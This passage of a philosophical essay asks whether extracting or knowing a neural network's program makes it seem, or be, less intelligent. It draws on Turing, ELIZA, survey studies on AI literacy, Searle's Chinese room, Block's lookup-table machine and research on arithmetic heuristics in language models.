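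Comparing machines with people would separate the two:

| Who has the ability | Method unknown | Method known |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Full credit | Any loss of credit comes from knowing the method |
| A machine | Any loss of credit comes from its being a machine | Both can lower the credit |

A performer who names the weekday of any date in 2026 is an example for the top right corner. She has memorised one number for each month. October's is 3, so for 7 October she adds 7 and 3, divides by 7, and gets a remainder of 3. Counting from Sunday as 0, that is a Wednesday. An audience that learns she needs only twelve memorised numbers and one small sum will probably admire her less. Turing's remark about donkey-work belongs in the same corner, because he was talking about brains.

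AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, chose its moves with the help of trained networks. Critics dismissed it without having a readable program for what those networks had learned. Krašovec reports that they denied its intelligence on the grounds that it wasn't sentient, and his explanation doesn't depend on whether they knew its rules. He argues that people experience their own intelligence together with self-awareness, so admitting that a machine is intelligent pushes them towards believing that it is aware. They are sure that it isn't, so they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent.

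Krašovec's account is philosophical and isn't based on an experiment. He also judges intelligence by method himself, calling early AI programs unintelligent because they worked "by applying preset rules" but counting networks trained on data as intelligent because they make autonomous decisions. Decompilation challenges that distinction. Once someone has extracted three lines of code that find the most frequent symbol in a string, the network's rules look much like those of an early program, except that nobody wrote them in advance.

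His claim that the denial always comes after the success also seems too strong, since people who reject machine intelligence on principle can do so before seeing any results. The computing pioneer Douglas Hartree wrote in 1946, before there was any success to deny, that the new machines could do only "precisely what they are instructed to do".

### ELIZA's users

ELIZA appears to contradict the whole idea. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements into questions. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come, it asked whether her boyfriend had made her come here. A toy version of this behaviour is very short:

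```
def reply(sentence):
    replace "my" with "your" and "me" with "you"
    return the result as a question
```

ELIZA's users knew they were typing to a computer program, but many still confided in it and credited it with understanding. Weizenbaum was alarmed that such brief contact with such a simple program could affect ordinary people this way. Writers on technology now use "ELIZA effect" to mean the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than is there.

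However, knowing that something is a program is much less than knowing its rules. A user who had only heard that ELIZA was software could neither explain nor predict its replies. Someone who has read the toy version can do both, and she may find it difficult to feel understood when she knows that "my sister annoys me" will come back as "your sister annoys you?". So ELIZA refutes the idea that people stop being impressed when they learn that they are dealing with a machine, but not Turing's claim about people who have found out the rules.

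The sociologist Sherry Turkle's observations of ELIZA's users give Turing some support. Some users tried to work out the program's structure so that they could trick it and expose it as a mere machine, but many more avoided questions that they knew would confuse it. Turkle thought that they wanted to keep up the illusion that ELIZA could respond to them. They seem to have expected that testing the program would break the illusion.

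Being moved by a program also differs from judging it intelligent. Weizenbaum liked to tell the story of his secretary's conversation with ELIZA as an example of someone being fooled. His daughter Miriam later said he had missed the point, because the secretary needed an outlet for her feelings and was willing to use the program as one. If Miriam was right, a full explanation of the program might not have changed the secretary's response, because it didn't depend on how clever she thought the program was.

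### Why an exact copy leaves people impressed

The engineers who build language models seem to be better counterexamples than ELIZA's users, because many of them remain impressed even though they have the complete code and every weight. The researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers could inspect and alter the model freely, and its complexity struck them most.

But Turing's condition was being able to explain and predict the machine's behavior, and these engineers have only an exact copy of the model, which is as hard to read as the original. An engineer can run the copy to see what the model will do, but this tells her no more than running the model would, and she still couldn't have anticipated the result herself.

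Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance suggests why knowing a machine's rules would make it seem less intelligent. People often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess program expects it to protect its queen because it "wants" to win, and this works far better than trying to follow the program's calculations. When the rules fit in a short program, people no longer need to talk about what the machine wants. A reader of the Breakout program can predict the paddle's movement from the column where the ball will land, without assuming that the network is trying to keep the ball in play. The 16-million-line translation of a small transformer offers no such shortcut, so its reader still describes the network by what it seems to be doing.

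If this is the mechanism, an explicit program should make a machine seem less intelligent only if it is readable, and only to the extent that the reader can use it. Turing knew his machines' programs, but the machines often surprised him because he had worked out what they would do in a "hurried, slipshod fashion". He allowed that such surprises earn the machine no credit. But Proudfoot reports that if a machine that had learned did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that it "had originated something". A readable program for a trained network would remove many surprises of that kind, provided that someone worked through it.

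A pocket calculator doesn't fit well with the explanation that a machine seems less intelligent once people can predict what it will do. It multiplies 7,319 by 4,862 faster than its owner can, and she doesn't know what the answer will be, but she isn't tempted to call it intelligent. Apparently it is enough for her to know that there is a fixed procedure she could carry out on paper. Being able to predict the answer seems to matter less here than having a rough idea of the kind of rule involved.

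In the other case, someone dismisses a language model as statistics, or as a machine for guessing the next word. Both descriptions are true as far as they go, but neither helps anyone predict how the model will answer a question about tax law or explain how it adds 36 and 59. Even so, such a description is enough to make the model stop seeming intelligent to some people. They may be discounting the ability because a machine has it, and using the description to justify doing so. Or they may feel that they know the model's rules when they have learned only what kind of system it is.

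It is plausible that only a readable program should make a machine seem less intelligent. Someone who wants her opinion to follow what she has learned has little reason to revise it after seeing an exact copy of a large model. But the claim is doubtful as a description of how people behave, since they seem to revise their opinions after learning much less. Whether even a readable program justifies a lower opinion depends on what the program turns out to be.

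### What experiments have measured

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin ran five studies, with 5,111 participants, on how news of AI changes people's view of human nature. They sorted 20 human attributes by how much people thought AI shared them. Using logic and language counted as shared, while having a personality or holding beliefs counted as distinctively human. In the main experiment, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships as more essential than the others did.

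Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect. They varied what people read, so the difference between the groups is evidence that the reading caused it. But the reading was news that machines can do more, no group read an explanation of a method, and the ratings were about people. The result therefore fits the idea that people redraw the boundary when machines catch up, but doesn't show whether they think less of a particular machine after learning how it works. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will eventually get used to AI's advances and stop redrawing the boundary.

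Research on what people know about AI comes closer to Turing's claim. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and compared the scores with their attitudes toward it. People who knew less about AI tended to want to use it more, although most people the researchers polled expected the opposite.

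Two of the studies measured whether AI seemed magical, with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the United States, each extra right answer on a 25-question test went with a rating 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale. Someone with ten more right answers would therefore rate AI about 0.9 points less magical. The other study, of 1,000 people, used a 17-question test and asked about several attitudes at once. Multiplying its coefficients by five gives the typical difference between two people whose scores are five answers apart, which is a wide gap on that test:

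| Seven-point rating | Difference with five more right answers |
|---|---|
| AI seems magical | −0.65 |
| AI inspires awe | −0.70 |
| Fear of what AI will do to humanity | −0.45 |
| Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.20 |
| AI is capable of tasks such as driving a car or composing a song | +0.35 |

In the last row, people who knew more found AI less magical but more capable. These figures fit Turing's view if "seems intelligent" means that a machine inspires wonder, but count against it if the phrase means that the machine seems able to do difficult things. Nobody in these studies rated AI's intelligence itself, so the figures can't show which meaning people would have had in mind.

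The type of task also mattered. In another study, again of 1,006 people, Tully and colleagues varied whether the tasks seemed to require distinctively human attributes. People who knew less about AI were keener to hand it the tasks that seemed to require them, while people who knew more were keener to hand it the other tasks. Knowledge seems to reduce AI's appeal mainly when the machine appears to be doing something human, which is when it can seem most magical.

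All the results on knowledge are correlational. Tully and colleagues measured how much people knew but did not teach them anything, so they did not test their suggestion that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. The causation could also run the other way, if people who find AI magical are less inclined to study it. Careless respondents might also have affected the results, since they would get questions wrong and might agree with any statement. That could explain why low scorers reported more magic, awe and fear, but it should also have raised their ratings of AI's capability, which were lower. These tests also differ from the case of Turing's observer, because a person can know a good deal about AI in general without having found out the rules of any one system.

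An explanation can also make people view a machine more favourably. Tully and colleagues cite 2022 work by Tomaino and others, in which customers who were refused a service by an algorithm were less dissatisfied if they had received an explanation of the algorithm's overall goal. This explanation was about one system, but it covered the system's purpose rather than its method, and the work measured satisfaction, not perceived intelligence.

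Neither Santoro and Monin nor Tully and colleagues showed anyone a program extracted from a network. The Breakout network would suit an experiment that did, because it has both an exact copy and a short decompiled program. Everyone would watch the same recorded games and rate the player's intelligence. The first group would get no explanation, the second would get the list of 20,486 weights with the arithmetic, and the third would get the decompiled program. A fourth group would read only that the player multiplies and adds numbers, to test whether people rate a machine lower even when they learn nothing useful about it. Telling half of each group that the player was a person would help separate how much ratings fall because the player is a machine from how much they fall because its method is known.

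Participants would also have to predict the paddle's next moves. If Turing was right about explaining and predicting, ratings should fall most among those who read the decompiled program, and within that group, among those who predict well. If ratings on a seven-point scale typically vary by 1.5 points from person to person, detecting a 0.4-point difference between two groups would take about 225 people in each.

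## Whether writing out the program could remove intelligence

An experiment like that would measure how intelligent the Breakout player seems, but it couldn't show whether the player is intelligent, or whether it stops being intelligent once somebody writes out its program. According to one argument, a running copy keeps whatever intelligence the network had. An opposing argument is that a program never understands anything, so a network that amounts to a program can't have either.

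### The argument for preservation

1. An exact copy of a network performs the same computation as the network.
2. Whether a system is intelligent depends only on its behaviour or on its computational organisation, meaning the pattern of steps that leads from its inputs to its outputs.
3. So a running copy is as intelligent as the network.

The conclusion is about a running copy because a program that nobody runs does nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't cause even a simple addition. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied people who overlook this by arguing that nobody can make a cake by following a recipe, since recipes are only symbols, symbols aren't enough to make something crumbly, and cakes are crumbly. A reader who finds nothing intelligent in a printout of microgpt's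 code and weights is therefore right, but would be equally right about the original weights when the computer is off.

Chalmers and Ned Block argue that a system runs a program only if it would also have done the right thing in other circumstances. They are replying to the objection that running a program is too easy to mean much. The molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements probably matches the steps of the XOR network on the inputs (0, 1), where h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and the output is 1. But if both inputs had been 1, the network would have computed 2 for h1, 1 for h2 and 0 for the output, and nothing about the wall would have made its molecules match those steps.

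It is safe to assume that a copy of an ordinary digital network performs the same computation, as long as the copy also rounds in the same way. That assumption is false for Thompson's tone-detecting circuit, and it is less certain for a readable program, which may not match the network on untested inputs.

The premise about what intelligence depends on is more controversial, although it is consistent with two rival views. Behaviourists think intelligence depends on the answers a system gives, and functionalists think it depends on the steps that produce them. An exact copy preserves both, whereas a lookup table would preserve only the answers. Even if intelligence depends on how observers respond to a system, interrogators who see only the answers would respond to the copy and the network in the same way.

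People who reject this premise often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers answers that a simulation of something is the real thing whenever being that thing depends only on organisation. A storm needs water, so a simulated one isn't a storm, but a simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, and a copy of the Breakout network scores real points. If intelligence is the ability to find good answers to a wide range of problems, it seems to depend only on organisation too. Someone who thinks intelligence also requires a certain history or physical make-up will disagree.

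### A person with pencil and paper

The preservation argument is hardest to believe when the machine is a person doing arithmetic. She could spend ten hours scoring one letter with microgpt without knowing that the numbers have anything to do with names. The operator of Turing's paper chess machine needn't know that "N–QB7" is a chess move either, or even that chess exists.

In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

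According to the preservation argument, the students or the person with the paper, taken as a system, have whatever intelligence the copied network has. This sounds absurd partly because people look for that intelligence in the person. Her own knowledge and opinions don't affect the result, since anyone who did the sums correctly would get the same letter.

The slowness also makes the conclusion sound absurd, and philosophers disagree about whether speed matters to intelligence. Dennett says that speed is "of the essence" because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond won't survive. Tim Maudlin replies that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking. If people met aliens who thought a thousand times faster, they wouldn't conclude that humans had never understood human languages.

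Each of them is partly right, as Breakout shows. Astra's network has 815 non-zero weights, so at ten seconds per multiplication a person would need at most about two and a quarter hours to calculate one move. She will score as well as the network if the simulated game waits between moves, but if the ball keeps moving in real time, she will miss it long before she finishes her first calculation. Speed therefore matters for tasks with a deadline, but it doesn't change which answer the steps lead to. A copy on a similar computer needn't be slower than the original, so speed gives no reason to doubt that an ordinary copy is as intelligent.

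### The argument for deflation

1. Every step that a program performs is mechanical and understands nothing.
2. A running program consists only of such steps.
3. So nothing in a running program understands anything.

This conclusion is about understanding. To conclude that the system isn't intelligent, one must also assume that intelligence requires understanding. Someone who judges intelligence by results could accept all three statements and still call the Breakout player intelligent in its narrow way.

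An early version appears in Leibniz's *Monadology*, an essay he began in 1714. He imagines a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged until a visitor can walk into it as if it were a mill. The visitor would find "only parts that work upon one another", and nothing that explains a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

He uses "perception" to mean a state in which one simple thing represents many things, and he says it need not be conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, he believed that even plants and inanimate objects have a mind or something analogous to one. He argued that shapes and motions can't explain perception, wherever it occurs. Scholars still disagree about how the argument is meant to work. *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*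 surveys three readings and adds a fourth to account for some of the passages in which the mill appears.

On a simple reading, Leibniz's argument proves too much. A visitor to an XOR network the size of a mill would find one part that adds two numbers, another that adds the same numbers and subtracts one, and a third that combines the results. None of these parts computes exclusive or by itself, but together they do, and nobody concludes that exclusive or must belong to something without parts. A defender of Leibniz can reply that the visitor could work out what the XOR network computes from its parts, whereas nobody can derive a perception from the parts of a machine. This difference is real but may only reflect how little anyone understands about perception.

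### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known modern version is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He was responding to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger will say no, although the story leaves this out. The program could answer such questions too, because it stored background information about restaurants.

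Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for which symbols to hand back. He can follow the rules by looking only at the symbols' shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands, but he doesn't understand the Chinese ones at all.

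Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. If strong AI is true, there could be a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. He means the argument to cover every possible program, so it doesn't depend on the limits of Schank's, which could discuss little besides restaurants.

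### The systems reply

Many critics accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, just as a processor chip doesn't understand a chatbot's conversation. But they think the whole system, which includes the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, does understand Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know that a certain symbol refers to hamburgers. Some critics say that the man would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the only reason to credit the second with understanding is that it produces the right outputs, and that whether this is enough is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, so by the same reasoning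 it would understand things too.

The critics' best answer is that Searle could fail to understand Chinese even if running the program created someone else who did. If people outside asked Searle in English how tall he is, he would give his own height, but his height, breakfast and opinions have no influence on the replies to questions in Chinese. The philosopher David Cole concludes that if anyone understands the Chinese questions, it is a different person from Searle, with memories and beliefs that come from the program.

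Jack Copeland argues that even if Searle memorised the rules and still didn't understand Chinese, it wouldn't follow that no part of him understood it. When a person catches a cricket ball, parts of her brain may solve difficult equations that she can't solve herself.

Neither point proves that the system understands anything. But Searle claims that it definitely doesn't, and his evidence is about the man rather than the system. His example also depends on imagining what it would be like to know the rules by heart. For a large language model, the rules would include millions of pages of numbers, and nobody has much idea what memorising those would be like.

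Other critics concede that a program in a closed room can't understand, but think it could if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs. Its symbol for hamburgers would then have some connection with hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot, where the camera's signals reach him as additional symbols that mean nothing to him. Jerry Fodor replies that this shows only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong connection between a word and the world, and that another connection might work.

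### The causal powers of brains

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He also allows that Martians whose brains are made of different stuff might think. But he insists that anything that thinks must have causal powers equal to those of a brain, meaning the physical capacity to produce mental states. He sees no more reason to expect understanding from a computer simulation of understanding than to expect milk from a simulation of lactation.

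Searle thinks that even a perfect simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain would not understand Chinese. Suppose the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, the junction where one neuron affects another. The program tells him which valves to turn, and after the right sequence of "firings" the Chinese answers come out. Searle says that the man and the pipes don't understand Chinese, either separately or together, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding.

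If John Searle is right that understanding depends on the brain's causal powers, and if intelligence requires understanding, the preservation argument fails, because intelligence would depend on more than behaviour and organisation. But Searle doesn't say which of the brain's physical properties matter. Steven Pinker objects that the relevant powers seem to lie in how neurons are connected, which a program can copy. A running computer also has causal powers, since it is a physical machine whose states cause other states.

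Searle replies that a program as such only has the power to produce its next step. Any other powers belong to the particular machine, and the same program could run on a machine without them. That is true, but it matters only if understanding depends on those other powers. The disagreement is about whether it does, as making milk does, or whether running the right program is enough, as it is for addition. The Chinese room doesn't settle this.

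### From mindless parts to a capable whole

Critics of the deflationary argument say that it commits the fallacy of composition by assuming that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote that "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." The inference does hold for some properties. If no part of a machine contains copper, neither does the machine. But a machine can weigh a tonne even if no part of it does, so anyone who uses the deflationary argument needs a reason to think that the inference holds for understanding.

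The Churchlands argued that our inability to imagine how mindless steps could add up to understanding doesn't show that they can't. In their example, a man waves a magnet in a dark room. Moving a magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so he concludes that light can't consist of such waves. His hand moves only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Intuitions about a slow, small-scale version of a process can be badly wrong about the real thing. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blamed its method of matching symbols by rules. They thought of the brain as a network that transforms lists of numbers, which is also a fair description of a trained neural network.

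Dennett has a more constructive reply. In a passage from his 1978 book *Brainstorms*, which Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes and partly revises, he describes how to explain an intelligent system without assuming intelligence somewhere inside it. One divides the system into simpler parts, as if each were a little person with a limited job, and then divides those parts again. At the bottom are workers with jobs so simple that they "can be replaced by a machine". The Breakout network divides up like this:

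```
player           keeps the ball in play
    tracker      finds which way the ball is moving
    predictor    finds the column where it will land
    mover        steers the paddle to that column
        units    multiply, add and compare with zero
```

The predictor needs less skill than the player, and a unit needs none. If the units had to understand the game, the explanation of the player's skill would be circular. Dennett can therefore accept the deflationary argument's premise that every step is mechanical and involves no understanding, because a successful explanation has to end in such steps.

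Lycan's *Consciousness* (1987) defends a similar view, which he calls homuncular functionalism, from the Latin "homunculus" ("little man"). He extends it to conscious beings, which he sees as hierarchies of parts that represent things.

Searle could accept the full decomposition of the Breakout player, because it explains how the network plays, and he denies only that the network understands anything. Decomposition shows how mindless parts can produce an ability. To extend this to understanding, one would have to show that understanding is the same kind of ability.

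Dennett once thought that the parts of a brain resembled clerks in an orderly office, but he now believes that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence. A computer's circuits get all the power they need, which may be why people feel that a computer couldn't care about anything. He says the reason would be how its parts get their resources, since silicon is no less suitable a material for caring than organic molecules. Gesell and De Brigard (2018) argue that his change of mind reveals a tension between explaining a system by its beliefs and goals and explaining it by its design. If computers lack something for Dennett's reason, a network on an ordinary computer lacks it before anyone makes an exact copy, so the copying can't have removed it.

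### What a full account of neurons would do

Another reply to the deflationary argument is that it would also rule out understanding in people. Each neuron responds to chemicals and passes on signals without understanding anything. If that is all the brain does, then by the same reasoning nobody understands anything. Since people do understand things, the reasoning must be faulty. Ray Kurzweil applied Searle's argument to the brain in this way, noting that the brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves.

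This parity reply works against the numbered argument, which infers that the whole is mindless because each step is. A defender can answer that Searle's argument doesn't rely on that inference. Searle argues that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because he could run the program and still not understand. On his view, a complete account of neurons would describe the physical processes that cause understanding, so it would explain understanding without giving a reason to deny it.

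The defender can add that the evidence for understanding also differs between people and machines. People know from their own case that they understand their native language, so a theory of the brain has to account for this. With a machine, understanding is a hypothesis to explain its behaviour, and the program already explains the behaviour without it. Searle says that asking how anyone knows that other people have minds doesn't answer his argument, and that the study of the mind shouldn't require anyone to "feign anesthesia" at the start.

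Critics ask why the brain's chemistry should matter if a substitute would do the same job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a thought experiment by Zenon Pylyshyn, in which surgeons gradually replace a person's brain cells with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. Pylyshyn says that, on Searle's view, the person would keep speaking exactly as before but "eventually stop meaning anything by it". She could never report the loss, because the chips would make her say that she understood perfectly well. Cuda (1985) makes a related argument, about tiny people who are experts in neurophysiology, against physicalists who share Searle's objections to functionalism. He says that even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't prove functionalism.

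Searle's defender can accept that understanding might fade without any change in behaviour. This position is uncomfortable, partly because natural selection can favour understanding only if it affects what animals do. She can reply that evolution had only biological materials to work with, so understanding may have come with the most readily available way of producing clever behaviour. That explains how understanding could have evolved, but she must still accept a kind of understanding that no behavioural test could detect.

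### Intelligence without consciousness

Some of this dispute is about consciousness. Searle's 1980 paper is mainly about understanding and intentionality, the property some mental states have of being about something. By 2010, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was also describing its conclusion in terms of consciousness. But a program might understand language without being conscious, and a robot that understands no language might still be as conscious as a dog.

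A thought experiment by Block shows why intelligence should be kept separate from consciousness. Every citizen of China gets a list of phone numbers and calls them whenever their own phone rings. The pattern of calls copies the pattern of neurons firing in the brain of someone in pain. Many people find it incredible that the nation as a whole would then be in pain. If the calls instead copied a brain solving a chess problem, it would be much easier to accept that they could produce the right move, and anyone who doubted it could check the move on a board.

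Some theories make consciousness depend on a system's physical organisation and not on its program. Searle's does, because he thinks brains produce consciousness biologically. So does the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which measures how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. Under that theory, two machines that run the same program can differ in consciousness. If a theory of this kind is right, moving a network to another type of chip could change whether it is conscious without changing its answers or its ability to solve problems.

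Some research on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when the flow of information between areas of the brain breaks down, which is a little evidence for theories based on information processing. But such a breakdown is also a physical change in how parts of the brain affect one another, so it doesn't rule out the physical theories.

### What extraction adds

Writing out a digital network's program doesn't remove any intelligence from the network. As its builders know, the network was already a program before anyone extracted one from it. Suppose Astra's Breakout network plays on Monday and someone decompiles it on Tuesday. If the deflationary argument is sound, the network already understood nothing on Monday, and if it is unsound, decompiling the network doesn't make the argument sound.

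Searle's own discussion supports this. He says that people would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved just like a person and they knew nothing more about it. Once they learned that a man inside was following formal rules, they would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". They could conclude this without reading the rules, however long or short they were. Someone who accepts this reasoning should therefore have applied it from the start to every network on an ordinary computer, whether or not the network had a readable program.

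Extracting the program makes the premises easier to picture. Most people picture nothing in particular when they hear that a network only multiplies and adds, but a reader of the Breakout program can see that the network merely compares the column where the ball will land with the paddle's position. Leibniz's mill and Searle's room create the same impression by putting an observer inside the machine.

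The strength of the impression depends on what the observer can see. The list of weights and the arithmetic correspond to the parts of the mill, which act on one another without showing what they achieve. A decompiled program also contains the levels between the arithmetic and the play, such as the tracker and the predictor, which show how the arithmetic leads to good play. For Breakout, at least, the readable program provides the kind of explanation that Leibniz's visitor couldn't find for perception.

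## When the extracted program is a reason to think less, or more, of the system

Extracting a network's program can't make the network less intelligent, but it may show that the network was less intelligent than its answers suggested. Suppose two networks give the right sum for every pair of numbers below 100, and extraction shows that one stores 10,000 sums while the other adds column by column and carries. Most people would think better of the second. A behaviourist can explain this by how differently the two would behave on larger numbers. Testing whether the method matters in itself requires a case where the behaviour is right for every input and only the method is suspect.

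### Block's conversation machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, constructed such a case. He was attacking the definition of conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone types. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the definition is right, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a huge team could in principle list every one in which one side's replies are sensible.
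3. A machine could search the list for a conversation that begins like the current one and type the next sentence from it. It would reply sensibly to anything.
4. This machine is not intelligent.
5. So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The programmers might give the machine a consistent personality by writing down whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. If the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

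The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which he supports with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and passes each one's moves on to the other. Jones is certain to get one point out of two, from a win and a loss or from two draws. Anyone who learns his method will stop treating the games as evidence of his ability, because they reflect only the grandmasters' ability.

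Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident, rather than a person, had produced its list, because all it does is match and copy. He thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, but admits that he can't say much about what this is. He doesn't require the processing to be like ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they were our equals in conversation and science but their minds worked differently. By the same standard, a network that adds by rotating around a circle shouldn't be judged less intelligent merely because people don't add that way.

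*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. A critic who takes this view has to find something the machine gets wrong or can't say. One candidate is this morning's news, which a list finished last year would not cover. Block answers that an intelligent person can also be ignorant of the news, like Robinson Crusoe on his island.

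### How big the table would be

A language model's context is the text it can take into account at once. For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens, a table with a row for every possible context would need 50,000^1,000 rows. That is about 10^4,699, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those rows would be gibberish. Block counts only meaningful sentences. He assumes 10^15 choices at each turn and 100 turns in an hour, which gives an estimate of 10^1,500 conversations. He also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores a single reply to each remark. If the machine writes half of the 1,000 tokens, only the other half can vary, which leaves about 10^2,349 branches.

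Real models are far too small to store a separate answer for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token fits in two bytes, so a table with a one-token answer for every two-token input would take 5 gigabytes. That would fit within the 16 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 8B's weights. A table for every three-token input would take 250,000 gigabytes.

One objection to Block is that a machine that could never be built shows little about real ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing claimed only that a machine's ability to hold a conversation would be good grounds for supposing it was intelligent. Someone who agrees can admit that Block's machine is conceivable and still ignore it in practice, because no machine anyone will ever talk to can work that way.

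Block replies that he needs only a logical possibility, since the definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is. Physics might also allow more than it seems to, for instance if matter turned out to be infinitely divisible and could store unlimited information. And the designers could cut the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or use a few stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks to imitate a bored, rambling person. Neither shortcut helps much. With 850 words, there are still about 10^2,929 ways to fill a context of 1,000 words, and Block concedes that tricks only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

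Dennett suggested amending the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He seems right about the definition, though his critics also seem right about the evidence, since a system that fits on a disk and handles long, arbitrary conversations can't be answering entirely by lookup. But it could still store many answers and use crude rules for the rest, and its size alone won't show how much it relies on each.

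### Stored answers, partial rules and general procedures

An extracted program can show this, and it also predicts how the network will do on unfamiliar inputs. Take three networks that trained on 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100 and give the right sum for all 3,000:

| What the program turns out to be | The other 7,000 pairs | 347 + 285 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Guesses, nearly all wrong | No row for it |
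| A patchwork of partial rules, such as rough size plus last digit | Mostly right, with some answers off by exactly ten | Perhaps the right last digit, with the rest unreliable |
| A general procedure, such as adding by columns and carrying | Right | 632, and right for longer numbers until it runs out of room |

Tests on new inputs can distinguish these cases without examining the system's internals, but only for the inputs tested. The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the standard illustration in 1982. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. By that rule she should have answered 5, and all her past sums fit both rules. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply this to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for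 Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, arguing that success on any finite test, even one made of unfamiliar inputs, doesn't establish which rule a model has learned.

Extraction answers part of this worry. A network's weights already fix what it will output for 68 plus 57, and a decompiled program for a quus network would contain a line about 57 that a reader could spot before testing any inputs that trigger it. But a decompiler that checks its program only on sampled inputs could miss that line. The program also doesn't establish what the network *ought* to output, which is the part of the problem that interested Kripke most.

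When Barman and colleagues tested models on addition, accuracy was close to perfect for numbers no longer than those in training and collapsed for longer ones. They examined six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range, some considerably, but none got rid of the collapse. They think a system that had really acquired the rule would get worse gradually, as it ran short of memory or precision.

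That expectation is sensible, but a sudden collapse doesn't prove that the rule is missing. A network might add each column correctly but lose track of which column it is on. Work that Barman and colleagues cite finds that success with longer numbers depends heavily on how a model represents positions. Unlike a score, a readable program could show whether the error is in adding the digits or in tracking the columns.

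### Arithmetic by many small rules

The best-known patchwork found in ordinary language models is for arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four models released between 2021 and 2024, including two from Meta's Llama 3 family. It found that about 200 units (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get most arithmetic problems right. Each unit responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly boosts the answers that fit. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one unit is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180.

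Suppose the model is computing 226 − 68, and one such rule supports every answer from 150 to 180, a second every answer from 140 to 165, and a third every answer ending in 8. Only 158 gets support from all three. If the second rule fails to respond, 158 ties with 168 and 178, and the model may well choose wrongly.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important units into such types, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the type applied, and by less on other sums. The sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable rules on average than the ones it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail where too few rules applied. They called the model's method a "bag of heuristics" and placed it between memorising answers and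 following an algorithm.

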